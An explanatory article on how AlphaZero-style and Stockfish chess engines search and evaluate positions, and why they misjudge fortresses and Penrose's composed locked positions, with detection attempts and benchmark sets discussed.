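# Fortresses and unusual puzzles as blind spots of neural chess engines

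## How AlphaZero-style engines choose a move

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, usually with a score for how good the position is for the side to move. The best engines have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years. Nearly all top engines now judge positions with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's rules. One family of these engines began in 2017 with AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself.

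These engines still misjudge some positions that a club player understands at a glance. The standard example is the fortress, a position in which the side with less material holds a draw because the opponent cannot break in. Other examples are locked positions composed by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and puzzles whose solution looks like a blunder. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues point out in *Diversifying AI* (2023) that people can solve most of the puzzles that trouble engines, although people are much weaker players.

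A chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the position where the search stops by giving it a numerical score. No program can search to the end of most games, so it has to judge unfinished positions. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, describes a 2008 online game in which this judgement went wrong. Rybka, then a leading program, had more material than the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura on a board with locked pawns. Its evaluation put it ahead, so it made a bad move to avoid a draw by repetition and eventually lost. Rybka evaluated positions using hand-written rules. AlphaZero replaced such rules with a learned evaluation and also changed the search.

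### Ratings, draw rules and notation

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and only the differences between them are meaningful. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, their expected average score per game is $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of about 57%, 100 points 64%, and 400 points 91%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the range of human ratings as roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. Engine lists use their own scales, so Stockfish's 3650 on one of them can't be compared directly with a grandmaster's 2800. An Elo rating averages over many games, most of which never come close to a locked position, so an engine could gain 100 points without getting any better at fortresses.

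A chess game can end in a draw without the players' agreement in a few ways. In stalemate, the side to move has no legal move and is not in check. A player can also claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Programs track the fifty-move rule with the half-move clock, which counts single moves (one player's turn each) since the last capture or pawn move. Engines score the game as a draw when the clock reaches 100.

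Researchers and programs pass positions around as a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN. Here is a short one:

`8/8/8/4k3/8/8/8/R3K3 w - - 12 61`

The first field lists the board from the eighth rank down to the first, with a slash between ranks. Digits count empty squares, capital letters are White's pieces, and lowercase letters are Black's. So Black has a king on e5, and White has a rook on a1 and a king on e1. The "w" means White is to move. The first dash means neither side can castle any more. The second means no pawn can be captured *en passant*, which is legal only right after a pawn advances two squares. The last two fields are the half-move clock, 12, and the move number, 61.

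White wins this position easily, since king and rook can force mate against a bare king in at most sixteen moves. If the fifty-move count in the FEN string were 99 instead of 12, the position would be a draw, because White has no mate in one and no capture or pawn move to reset the count. The diagram is the same in both cases, so an evaluation based only on the pieces cannot distinguish them. This is why AlphaZero's input includes the fifty-move count. It also includes some earlier positions, which a FEN string omits, so an engine that starts from a composed puzzle has no real history to use. The models of Monroe and colleagues fill the gap with copies of the earliest position available.

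### One network with two outputs

Zahavy and colleagues write AlphaZero's network as $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The output $p$ gives each move a probability, called its prior. The part of the network that produces the priors is the policy network. The output $v$ is a number that estimates the result of the game for the side to move, on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win 1. This estimate, made before any search, is called the raw value.

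The value and the priors come from the same network and share all but its final layers. If the shared layers miss something important about a locked board, both outputs can be less accurate.

An engine can play chess with the policy network alone by making whichever move has the highest prior. According to Zahavy and colleagues, this raw policy is about 1,000 Elo weaker than the full AlphaZero engine. By the formula above, it would score about 0.3% against the full engine.

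DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers started an open-source recreation, Leela Chess Zero (Leela), in 2018. Like AlphaZero's network, Leela's early networks were convolutional. Each layer combined information only from nearby squares, so information needed several layers to cross the board. Leela has used transformers since 2022, as Matovic notes in *Lc0 Blog Post*. Language models use transformers to process words, while Leela uses them to process the 64 squares. The input for each square records which of the twelve kinds of piece stands on it in the current position and the previous seven. In every layer, each square can draw on information from all the others, however far apart they are.

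In the design that Monroe and colleagues describe, an extra component called Geometric Attention Bias adjusts how strongly squares influence each other, depending on the position. For a white rook on c1, for example, it favours squares a rook's move away. The policy output scores every pair of starting and destination squares. The value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. This is more informative than a single number, because a value of 0 can mean either a dead draw or a wild position that either side may win.

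With search, the new architecture was over 100 Elo stronger than a convolutional network of about the same size. Without search, the raw policy's rating rose from 2096 to 2374. When the program instead tried each legal move and picked the one with the best resulting value, it solved 97.2% of 10,000 test puzzles, still without tree search. So the trouble with fortresses and composed puzzles is unlikely to be a general weakness in tactics.

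### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, called the root. "Monte Carlo" refers to the random games that older versions played to the end to evaluate a position. AlphaZero uses the network's value instead. One pass from the root to a new position is a simulation, and search budgets are counts of simulations.

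For every move in the tree the program stores its prior $P$, the number of visits so far $n$, the total value $W$ that those visits have brought back, and the average $Q = W/n$. A simulation starts at the root and has to pick a move to follow. It takes the one with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

$$Q + C \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

$Q$ is the move's average value so far. The rest is a bonus for exploring. $P$ is the prior, so moves that the policy network favours get a larger bonus. $N$ is the number of visits to the position in which the choice arises, and $n$ the number of visits to this particular move. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits and slowly recovers while the search is busy elsewhere. $C$ sets the weight of exploration against results. In AlphaZero it grows slowly with the search:

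$$C = \log\left(\frac{1+N+c_{\text{base}}}{c_{\text{base}}}\right) + c_{\text{init}}$$

where $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{init}}$ are constants that the designers set.

Suppose, for example, that $C$ is 1.25 and the root has had 400 visits, so $\sqrt{N}$ is 20. Move A has a prior of 0.60, 300 visits and an average value of 0.20. Its bonus is 0.05, so its score is 0.25. Move B has a prior of 0.05, three visits and an average value of 0.05. Its bonus is 0.31, so its score is 0.36. The next simulation therefore follows move B, even though its average value is lower.

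The program repeats this choice at each position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree, called a leaf. The network then returns priors and a value for the leaf. The program expands the leaf by adding its legal moves to the tree, each with its prior, zero visits and an average value of zero. If the leaf ends the game, by mate or under one of the draw rules, the program uses the exact result instead of the network's estimate.

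Finally, the program works back up the path and updates every move along it. It adds one to each move's visit count and adds the new value to the move's total, reversing the sign at alternate moves because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Suppose the simulation through move B returned −0.55. B's average over four visits drops to −0.10, its PUCT score falls to 0.15, and the next simulation goes to move A again.

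When the search budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. The searched value is the average value at the root, and it can differ considerably from the root's raw value. But it is almost entirely an average of raw values from positions further down the tree. Search therefore helps if the network evaluates those later positions more accurately than the root, or if some lines reach the end of the game. The priors matter too, because the search may take a long time to first visit a correct move with a very low prior.

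### Training on its own games

AlphaZero starts with random weights and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It plays games against itself, with a full search at every move. During the first 30 moves of a game it draws its move at random, with more-visited moves more likely, so that the games differ from one another. After that it always takes the most-visited move. (In tests on puzzles and in matches it does so from the start.)

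Each position from these games then becomes a training example with two targets. The target for the value $v$ is $z$, the result of the game: −1, 0 or 1. The target for the priors $p$ is $\pi$, the distribution over moves that the search returned, which reflects how it spread its visits. The network's weights change so as to reduce a single loss:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{T} \log p$$

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network gave 0.8 and the game was a draw, this term is 0.64. The second term multiplies each move's share in $\pi$ by the logarithm of its prior, adds up the products and reverses the sign. This term is smallest when the priors match the shares in $\pi$.

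This works because the search plays much better than the raw policy. The network learns to produce at once what previously took hundreds of evaluations, the next search starts from better priors and values, and the cycle repeats. Training takes a lot of computation, and Monroe and colleagues say that generating the games uses by far the most. AlphaZero still needed only about nine hours on thousands of Google's specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and losing none.

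With this loss, the loop can also reinforce its own mistakes. If the search hardly visits a move, the target for that move is close to zero, and training lowers its prior further. If the move was right, nothing in the loop corrects the error unless the search happens to discover that the move is good. The value has a similar problem. Its target is the result of a game the engine played against itself, so it reflects how that engine would finish the game, which may differ from the result under correct play.

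The self-play distribution is the range of positions that arise when two strong, identical players start from the usual position. Randomness in the first 30 moves widens this range, but only towards moves to which the search already gave some weight. A position is out of distribution when it is unlike those produced in training, such as a legal arrangement of pieces that no sensible game would reach. Chess is too large for the engine to learn completely, so, according to Zahavy and colleagues, training settles on one particular solution that may generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations. They add that puzzles can also be hard because the right move is counterintuitive or the plan is very long, both of which can happen in ordinary-looking positions.

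### Stockfish, and where the engines stand

Stockfish, the strongest engine in the world, does not belong to the AlphaZero family. It uses alpha-beta search, which gives a position the value of its best available move, assuming that the opponent also replies with the best move. MCTS instead averages the evaluations from its visits. When alpha-beta search finds a refutation, it lowers its evaluation of the move immediately, while in MCTS the refutation must first outweigh the more favorable evaluations from earlier visits.

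Alpha-beta search is named after two bounds that let the program skip work. Suppose White already has a move that guarantees 0.3. The program turns to a second move and finds that the first Black reply it examines reduces White's score to −0.2. The second move cannot be worth more than that to White, so the program skips Black's other replies. Stockfish adds many hand-designed heuristics for deciding how deeply to search each line.

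Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network called an NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network". A single move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation, which makes the network fast on ordinary processors. Leela Chess Zero's network is much larger and needs graphics chips. In the 2024 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Leela ran on two A100 cards. Roughly speaking, Stockfish examines far more positions than Leela but does far less computation on each.

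That championship, TCEC, is the main competition between engines. Leela finished ahead of Stockfish to win the TCEC Cup in 2023 and two TCEC Swiss tournaments in 2024, but Stockfish has won every season, cup and Swiss since. In the 2026 Premier Division, Leela scored 31 points and came third, behind Stockfish with 35 and a newcomer, Reckless, with 34, so it missed the final (Chessdom, *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*). Stockfish then beat Reckless 59–41 for its twelfth season title in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela is still close to Stockfish, and lost to it by only one point over 24 games in the TCEC Cup final in November 2026.

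The current release, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026 and is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions after rescoring them all with a strong Leela network. Stockfish still searches quite differently from Leela, but its evaluation is now partly derived from Leela's. So if both engines give a fortress the same wrong score, that is weaker evidence than two independent mistakes would be.

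## Why fortresses are misjudged by evaluation and by search

In a fortress, one side is ahead in material, sometimes by a queen or more, but can't win against correct defence. More exactly, a fortress is a set of positions with the attacker to move, where the defender can answer any move by returning to the set or reaching a draw some other way. The defender can stay in the set until a repetition or the fifty-move rule ends the game.

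For a fortress to hold, the attacker's pawns usually have to be blocked, with no sacrifice that opens a path for them. The attacker's king must have no way in, and the other pieces must have no target the defender can't protect. The defender also needs a harmless move every turn, because chess players can't pass. When a player has only bad moves and must make one of them, it is called zugzwang.

### Two fortresses, and the problem of building one

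The smallest common fortress has four pieces. White has a king, a dark-squared bishop and a pawn on the a-file, and Black has only a king, on a8. The pawn would promote on a8, but that is a light square, so White can never attack it. Black moves the king between a8 and whichever neighbouring square is free. If White takes away the neighbouring squares, the result is stalemate. By the usual count White is four pawns ahead. An engine can look this ending up in a tablebase, a database of exact results, but tablebases cover only positions with few pieces.

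Locked pawn chains can hold out against far more material, with the board nearly full. This is the end of a problem that W. E. Rudolph published in 1912:

`3k4/1r2p3/r2pPp2/b1pP1Pp1/1pP3Pp/pP2K2P/P7/8 b - - 0 6`

Black is two rooks and a bishop ahead. White's eight pawns form a wall that runs from a2 up to e6 and down to h3, and a black pawn stands directly in front of each one. All the white pawns are on light squares, where Black's dark-squared bishop can't attack them, and Black's own pawns block the rooks. Black can only try to open the wall by offering a rook on a square such as b5 or c6, where a white pawn could take it, but White ignores the offer and moves the king.

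A club player can see that this position is a draw, but finding it from the start of the problem is much harder. Six moves earlier White still has two bishops, and the solution gives up both while the pawns advance, mostly with check. If an engine scores the final wall as lost for White, that score gives it no basis for choosing this line, even if it searches every move. An engine that scores the wall correctly can still miss the line if its search drops the first sacrifice too early.

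The attacker needs the same foresight. In a 1970 game, Laszlo Hazai put his queen where Arshak Petrosian's knight could take it. Petrosian took it, and Hazai's pawns then closed the board for a draw. Petrosian could have won more slowly by bringing his king to a4 and his knight to b3, then capturing the pawn on a5. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, reported that the leading programs of their time all took the queen too.

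People also see fortresses that aren't there. In a 1959 game Norman Whitaker announced a draw with a rook against a queen, but tablebases show that his opponent had a forced win in 19 moves. For more than a century theorists believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops. Tablebases show that the bishops usually win, although it can take 66 moves. So human judgement is a good guide when the board is completely locked, but less reliable when the defence depends on exact piece placement.

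### How the wrong value gets through the search

In self-play, a side that is a rook ahead nearly always wins, so AlphaZero's network learns to give such positions a raw value close to 1. Misjudging the rare exceptions adds little to its training error. If one in 1,000 of these positions were a fortress and the rest were wins, a network that gave all of them 0.999 would have an average squared error of only about 0.001.

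Search can correct a bad value if the positions further down the tree are easier to evaluate. In a fortress they generally aren't, because the attacker's pieces have moved but the material and pawns are the same, so the evaluation repeats its mistake. Averaging the leaf values reduces independent errors. With 10,000 leaves, random errors of typical size 0.5 average out to about 0.005. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the leaves share. If the network evaluates every leaf at +0.9, the searched value stays at +0.9 no matter how many simulations the engine runs.

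Some lines do reach a draw, and those count as exactly 0. Say that a fraction $d$ of the visits ends this way and all the other leaves still read +0.9. The average is then

$$0.9\,(1-d)$$

This falls to 0.25 only when $d$ reaches about 0.72, so about 72% of all visits must end in draws before the score looks like a small advantage.

PUCT makes such a share hard to reach because it sends simulations towards moves with high averages. Suppose the attacker has two moves, each with a prior of 0.5. One leads straight to a draw and always returns 0, while the other keeps manoeuvring and always returns +0.9. With $C$ at 1.25, the drawing move gets roughly 70 of the first 10,000 visits, and the average stays at 0.89. Avoiding the draw is sensible if there is a win to find, but in a fortress it means that nearly all simulations go to lines that haven't ended yet, where the value is still wrong.

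Those lines can run for 100 single moves after a capture or a pawn move before reaching the fifty-move draw. Even if the attacker had only two reasonable moves at each turn and the defender one, there would be $2^{50}$ different lines of that length, about a million billion. The attacker can also delay the draw by moving a pawn or giving up a piece, which resets the half-move clock.

Repetition would end the game sooner, but the attacker doesn't have to repeat. Three bishops that all move on squares of one colour can stand on those 32 squares in up to

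$$\frac{32 \cdot 31 \cdot 30}{6} = 4{,}960$$

ways. (Penrose's best-known position has three such bishops.) Pawns on the same squares reduce the number, but the attacker only needs about fifty different arrangements to last until the fifty-move rule applies. To a human the arrangements are all alike, because no bishop can ever leave its colour. The search tree has a separate entry for each, and every new one comes with another +0.9.

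Stockfish's alpha-beta search scores a position by its best line instead of an average, but this doesn't help with fortresses because a single line without a draw is enough to keep the score up. Ajedrecista, a contributor to the chess programming forum TalkChess, quotes the draw test in Stockfish's code, which covers only repetition and a half-move clock above 99 (unless the position is checkmate). A fortress meets neither condition until late in the game.

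Engines can also reduce the score as the half-move clock rises. One older version of Stockfish, with both a hand-written evaluation and a network, multiplied the result by $(195-c)/211$, where $c$ is the clock's value. An advantage of 6 pawns becomes 5.5 at $c=0$ and 3.8 at $c=60$. This might lead the attacking engine to try something else before the game is drawn. But the formula treats a fortress and a slow win the same way, and a pawn move resets the clock and raises the score again.

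### Looking for a score that has stopped moving

Guid and Bratko tried to detect fortresses from the engine's wrong scores. In a won position, deeper search normally finds progress, such as a pawn closer to promotion, and the evaluation rises. In a fortress there is no progress to find, so their test runs an ordinary engine at increasing depths and checks whether the evaluation stops changing. Another sign of a fortress is that several moves get almost the same score, because they all lead to the same aimless play.

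Once Petrosian has captured and the board is closed, White has a queen against a bishop. Rybka's score for this position stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 single moves. In another fortress, Rybka's five best moves had nearly identical scores from depth 9 onwards. Guid and Bratko then ran Rybka and a rival engine, Houdini, to depth 20 on twelve fortresses from a manual by the endgame specialist Mark Dvoretsky. Both engines' scores levelled off in all twelve. Houdini's still varied a little, but much less than one would expect in a won position.

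The result is consistent, but all twelve positions were fortresses, so the experiment doesn't show how often the test would wrongly identify other positions as fortresses. Guid and Bratko's paper includes two examples of a flat score in a won position. They also set no numerical threshold for "practically the same".

In the ending of king and rook against king, a 2006 version of Rybka scored every winning position at 4.92 once it searched at least four single moves deep. In 100 games against perfect defence from positions with mate in 16, it failed to win 19 times when searching to depth 10. It won every game when searching to depth 2, where the scores still varied. Later versions did not have this problem.

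The other example looks like a fortress but has a way through. White wins by pushing a pawn to g4 and then another to f5, giving up two of its three remaining pawns. With normal settings, Rybka didn't rank the first push first even at depth 30, and the scores of its top-ranked moves stayed flat. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the push ranked first at depth 17. Its score had been rising from depth 2, though it started well below the other moves' scores.

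They therefore proposed a second stage. If the main line shows no progress, the engine should search every move to a moderate depth, then spend more time on any whose score keeps rising. In this position, searching every move to depth 12 took under ten seconds on a 1.83 GHz computer. They called the method semi-automatic and didn't build it into an engine or measure its effect on playing strength.

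Guid and Bratko also thought that MCTS might detect fortresses, but they didn't test this. The older form of MCTS, which evaluates positions by playing random games, would probably have had a better chance than AlphaZero's version, because many random games on a locked board should end in draws.

### Crystal

Crystal is a version of Stockfish that Joseph Ellis first published in August 2019. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Crystal* describes it as an engine for solving problems, with code to detect fortresses and fixes for blind spots caused by pruning the search too aggressively. Version 3.0, released in September 2020, added support for NNUE evaluation.

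Ellis's TalkChess announcements name the fortress code without giving its exact rule, but they describe search changes relevant to fortresses. *Crystal* (2019), which Ellis posted as jhellis3 to introduce the engine, lists much less pruning as one of the main changes, so the program skips fewer unpromising moves. Near the root, it also reduces the search depth of such moves by less. A sacrifice that builds a fortress is the sort of move that normal pruning tends to discard. Ellis acknowledges in *Crystal Update* that the engine searches less deeply as a result.

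A later version added a preliminary test for game cycles. Such a test generally checks whether a player can return to an earlier position with one move. If so, that player can aim for a repetition, and the search can score the position as at least a draw without playing out all the moves. This works well when the attacker's pieces have few squares to move to, but it helps less against three free bishops, because the defender can't restore an earlier position after the attacker has moved a bishop to a new square.

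Building a fortress can still defeat Crystal. In the 2022 TalkChess thread *Crystal 5 KWK*, a user called fishpov posted this position, with White to move:

`7r/p3k3/2p5/1pPp4/3P4/PP4P1/3P1PB1/2K5 w - - 0 1`

White should play the king to d1 and head for the kingside, letting Black's rook take the bishop on g2. Once White later plays a pawn to f3, white pawns occupy or guard every square on the fourth rank. Black's king can't cross, and White's king only has to keep the rook out. Crystal 5 hadn't settled on the king move after three hours, or after twelve. Sting, an engine based on a much older Stockfish, chose it after about 13 minutes and scored it as a dead draw a minute later, after searching 12 billion positions. At the next depth, however, the score shifted to 0.28 pawns in Black's favour.

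### Leela's fortresses against Stockfish

Leela has no hand-written fortress code, yet it has saved games against Stockfish with fortresses. In April 2025 it was Black in a position that Stockfish scored as almost certainly winning for White. Leela gave up its queen on f5. According to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), the defence held because White's queen and two rooks had no square where they could enter Black's position. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than thirty moves and then gave up a rook to break in, but Black's pieces still covered all the queen's entry squares. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

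Leela had to choose the queen sacrifice, so it built the fortress as well as recognising it. We can't tell from the moves alone how much was due to the network and how much to the search.

In an earlier game, from the final of the twentieth TCEC season in January 2021, Stockfish went into an ending with two bishops against Leela's rook. Nay Lin Tun's *Leela saw this endgame fortress in 16 ply ahead* compares the engines' scores at move 22. Both engines predicted the same moves up to move 30, but Stockfish put White's advantage at 1.47 pawns and Leela put it at 0.65. The game was drawn.

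The two engines calculate their scores differently, so the gap between 1.47 and 0.65 doesn't mean much by itself. The recent drop in Leela's own score from 1.00 to 0.65 is more informative, though 0.65 is still too far from zero to indicate a confident draw. Nay Lin Tun adds that Leela hadn't planned the fortress when it gave up two knights for a rook at move 13, and that Stockfish's later play helped create it.

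Leela still used a convolutional network in 2021, so it judged this position correctly without a transformer. Both games show that a self-taught engine can handle some fortresses, but we can't infer a success rate from them, because people select such games for being remarkable and Leela has failed on other fortresses, including some in the tests by grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson that Zahavy and colleagues discuss.

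### Does it matter in practice?

Engine programmers have mostly decided that misjudging fortresses doesn't matter enough to fix. Versions of two older engines, Crafty and Black Diamond, had code that recognised walls of locked pawns and immediately scored them as draws, but its net effect was reportedly to lower their Elo. In the TalkChess thread *Idea for recognizing fortress/encouraging progress*, one programmer reports that a related idea made the engine Jazz weaker. A milder change worked in Joker, which raised the bonus for pawn moves once the half-move clock passed 50, so that it tried quiet manoeuvres first and advanced pawns only if those led nowhere.

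As a hypothetical example, if fortress code saved half a point in one game out of 200, the average score would rise by 0.0025, or about 1.7 Elo between equal opponents. But the code would also have to run at a great many positions that aren't fortresses, and the time this took could easily lower the engine's rating by more than 1.7 Elo. Stockfish's developers test over 10,000 possible improvements a year, according to Monroe and colleagues, and accept or reject them largely on the results of games. A change that helps in very few games is therefore hard to get accepted.

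Ellis's experience is a partial counterexample. After adjusting the fortress code and other parts of Crystal, jhellis3 (2020) reported in *Crystal Update* no apparent loss of strength and perhaps a small gain. But the report covered several changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fortress code. Keeping a separate engine up to date also causes problems. In *Crystal 8*, written before Crystal 9 was released in 2025, jhellis3 described a significant drop in performance after merging newer Stockfish code and wasn't sure whether there would be another version.

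Elo is also the wrong measure for some users. Guid and Bratko had in mind correspondence players and composers of chess studies, who have days to examine one position and want to know whether it is won. For them a false +6 is a serious error, even if it rarely comes up in engine matches. Fortresses can also matter in top engine matches, where a single point sometimes separates Leela from Stockfish, although Stockfish won the 2025 match despite Leela's queen sacrifice.

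The main objection to fortress-detection code is the time it takes to run an extra check at every position. This objection is weaker for a network that learns to recognise fortresses in training, because its evaluation takes no longer than before.

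## Penrose's positions and other puzzles built to mislead engines

In March 2017 the new Penrose Institute published a chess position and asked the public how White could draw, or even win. Its founder, Roger Penrose, had composed the position to mislead computers but not average players. The institute also asked solvers how they had found the answer, and hoped to scan the brains of the quickest.

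### The 2017 position

`8/p7/kpP5/qrp1b3/rpP2b2/pP4b1/P3K3/8 w - - 0 1`

White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, b4, c5, b6 and a7. Black is 29 points ahead by the usual piece values.

Of that material, only the three bishops can move. Black's own pieces and pawns occupy all five squares around the queen, and they block the rooks too. White pawns block the pawns on a3, b4 and c5, while Black's own rook and king block those on b6 and a7. The only empty square next to the black king is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards.

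All three bishops move on dark squares, and all four white pawns stand on light ones, so the bishops can never attack a pawn or check a king on a light square. White therefore draws by moving the king from one light square to the next, keeping away from the black king. Another light square is always available, so White is never in zugzwang. Black can't postpone the draw, because no black pawn can move and the bishops have nothing to capture. If White doesn't capture a bishop either, the half-move clock reaches 100.

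White has seven legal moves. The four king moves (to d1, d3, f1 and f3) all draw, and the three pawn moves lose. If the b-pawn takes the rook on a4, the black queen recaptures and is free. If the c-pawn takes the rook on b5, the queen recaptures with check, and one engine found a forced mate from there. Pushing the pawn to c7 gives up control of b7, so the black king can leave and make room for the pieces behind it.

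White can win only if Black helps by letting the bishops stop guarding c7 and c8 while the white king walks up to escort the pawn. ChessBase (2017) printed a seven-move line that ends in mate this way and called it a pointless helpmate.

### Wrong scores, correct moves

Doggers reported in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 still scored the position at −28 after five minutes, meaning that White was 28 pawns behind. ChessBase reported a Houdini 5 score of 24.91 in Black's favour after a search 34 single moves deep, and a score of 31.72 from the older Fritz 13. All three figures are close to the plain material count.

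Dann Corbit posted two long engine logs in *Penrose Puzzle*, a TalkChess thread that zenpawn started. The first engine's score was −27.98 at every depth from 17 to 63, by which time it had searched 592 million positions. Guid and Bratko proposed this kind of flat score as the sign of a fortress. But the score from the second engine, Komodo 10, went from −28.38 at depth 10 to −32.04 at depth 30 and −33.12 at depth 46. It moved further in Black's favor even though Black can't make any progress, so a test for flat scores could easily have missed this fortress.

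The wrong scores didn't make the engines lose. Both of Corbit's engines chose a king move, and he expected every strong engine to draw in actual play. Penrose agreed after readers had tried the position. Futility Closet reprints his comment that the programs had "played correctly and achieved a draw" although they scored the position as a likely win for Black. Some programs on low skill settings did worse as Black. They avoided repetition, lost their bishops one after another and finally let the c-pawn promote.

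The position is therefore an easy test of move choice, because a program that picked its first move at random would be right four times in seven. Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, preferred a study he had published in 1992, in which White is eight pawns down and must sacrifice more material to draw. Engines playing White choose the wrong plan and lose.

### Penrose's inference

Penrose took the position as evidence about the mind. He told The Telegraph that people achieve things that even the most powerful supercomputer can't, and suggested that quantum effects in the brain might be involved, an idea he acknowledged was controversial. He had already argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematicians reach some conclusions through an insight that no step-by-step procedure could reproduce. According to Plus Magazine's review, one of the book's examples was a chess computer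 that failed to account for a pawn barrier.

The chess position would support this only if no program could avoid the mistake. The institute came close to claiming that when it announced that the three bishops force a search that soon exceeds all the computing power on Earth. There may be that many possible lines, but they keep passing through the same positions. Black's other men occupy six of the 32 dark squares, leaving 26 for the three bishops, which can be arranged on them in 2,600 ways. The white king has at most 32 light squares, and either side may be to move, so fewer than 170,000 different positions can arise as long as White sticks to the plan. A program that stores the positions it has already searched could check them all in a moment.

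The engine programmer H. G. Muller similarly argued on TalkChess that a simple analysis of which piece blocks which shows that only the bishops will ever move, so the problem reduces to three bishops against a king. He estimated that generating a tablebase for that ending takes about a tenth of a second.

Zahavy and colleagues give two more general replies. The first is that chess is finite, so every position has a definite result that a program could compute in principle, though this is impractical for most positions. The second is that a program can learn these positions, since a version of AlphaZero that played practice games from them, without being told the answers, came to score nearly all of them correctly.

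Penrose could still say that such a program gets the right answer without understanding it, as he said of Fritz and Stockfish. But he could no longer support that claim by pointing to a failure in this position. His wider argument is about mathematical insight, and the chess example neither proves nor refutes it. Zahavy and colleagues concluded more modestly that there is a gap between how people and current engines handle such positions, and they collected more positions to measure it.

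### The Penrose set

The Penrose set has 53 positions, and the engine has to give the value of each one. Seventeen are the 2017 position and its variants, and 12 come from a second Penrose position with a similar idea. Zahavy's team composed 18 locked positions and took the remaining six from published fortresses, including some from Dvoretsky's manual. Most of the variants add or remove a piece or two, which changes the material and the number of possible moves but usually not the result.

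The appendix describes how Stockfish evaluated each position. These evaluations come from a web version that doesn't run at full strength, so they don't show what Stockfish can do at its best, but they are still useful for comparing variants. The material column in the table below leaves out Black's five queenside pawns, which are the same in every row.

| Pieces that can't move | Pieces that can | Material | Stockfish |
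|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, two rooks | One bishop | 22 | Draw (correct) |
| Queen, two rooks | Two bishops | 25 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks | One bishop, three pawns | 25 | Draw (correct) |
| Queen, two rooks | One bishop, four pawns | 26 | Wrong |
| Three rooks | One bishop | 18 | Draw (correct) |
| Three rooks | Two bishops | 21 | Wrong |

Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines go wrong beyond a certain amount of extra material. The table doesn't really fit that, since Stockfish was wrong at 21 and right at 22 and 25. The number of free bishops explains the results better, although not the row with four pawns. One bishop has only 26 squares to visit before it must repeat, while two bishops have 325 arrangements. Older engines showed a similar pattern. According to ChessBase, Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds once Friedel removed two of the three bishops, but not when he removed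 only one.

The second Penrose position points the same way:

`knb5/1b1p4/p1pPb3/P1P5/6p1/6Pp/7P/K7 w - - 0 1`

Black's knight and two of the three bishops can't move. The third bishop, on e6, is free, and the king can step to a7. Adding another free bishop on f7 made the position harder for Stockfish. Adding a rook or a pawn on a7 made it easier, even though the rook adds five pawns' worth of material. Either piece is stuck on a7 and takes away the king's only square, and Zahavy and colleagues think the engine then detects a likely stalemate.

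A few changes do alter the result. Without the bishop on c8, Black's trapped pieces get out and Black wins. Without the bishop on e6, White's king can walk across the board and take both kingside pawns, and White can then promote a pawn. White also wins with an extra knight on b6 and the black king on a7, but Stockfish wrongly evaluated one of the two versions of this position as a draw. It also evaluated a variant of the 2017 position as winning for Black, although White could mate in five by pushing a pawn from d5 to d6 to open a diagonal for a bishop.

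In one group of locked positions, Black only moves the king between f8 and e7, while White has one, four or nine bishops, all on light squares. Another position gives White thirteen bishops and five pawns, more than the sixteen men a player starts with. This position could never arise in a game, so an engine's failure on it is less informative than a failure on a fortress that could.

On the scoring scale, a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. The engine gets a point if its value after search is close to the correct one, normally within 0.25. For a drawn position, any value from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore earns the point. Zahavy and colleagues also used a stricter limit of 0.1 in some tests.

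By our count of the answers in the appendix, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, five are wins for the side to move and two are losses. A program that returned 0.5 for every position would score 86.8%. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 15 scored only 56.6% and Crystal 4.1 only 58.5%. Crystal missed 22 positions. Only seven positions aren't draws, so at least 15 of its misses must have been draws that it evaluated as too far from level.

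So the set is a reasonable test of whether an engine sees nonexistent wins in locked positions, but it has too few similar positions with a way through to test well whether the engine can tell them from fortresses. An engine could raise its score just by moving all its evaluations towards a draw. Averaging the success rates for wins, draws and losses would expose this, since the program that always returns 0.5 would drop to 33%. But with only two losses, the average would be very unstable. The 53 positions also contain only about 13 ideas when grouped by pawn structure, so an engine that solves one position often solves several.

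### The Challenge set

For the 15 puzzles of the Challenge set, the engine must give moves instead of a value. It gets one point for a puzzle if it finds every move of the solution and none otherwise. If a puzzle has more than one correct line, any of them counts, and if the opponent has several replies, the engine must have an answer to each. An engine with a 90% chance of finding each move would solve a five-move puzzle only 59% of the time. Nine of the puzzles are draws and six are wins, but an engine gets no points for simply calling every puzzle a draw.

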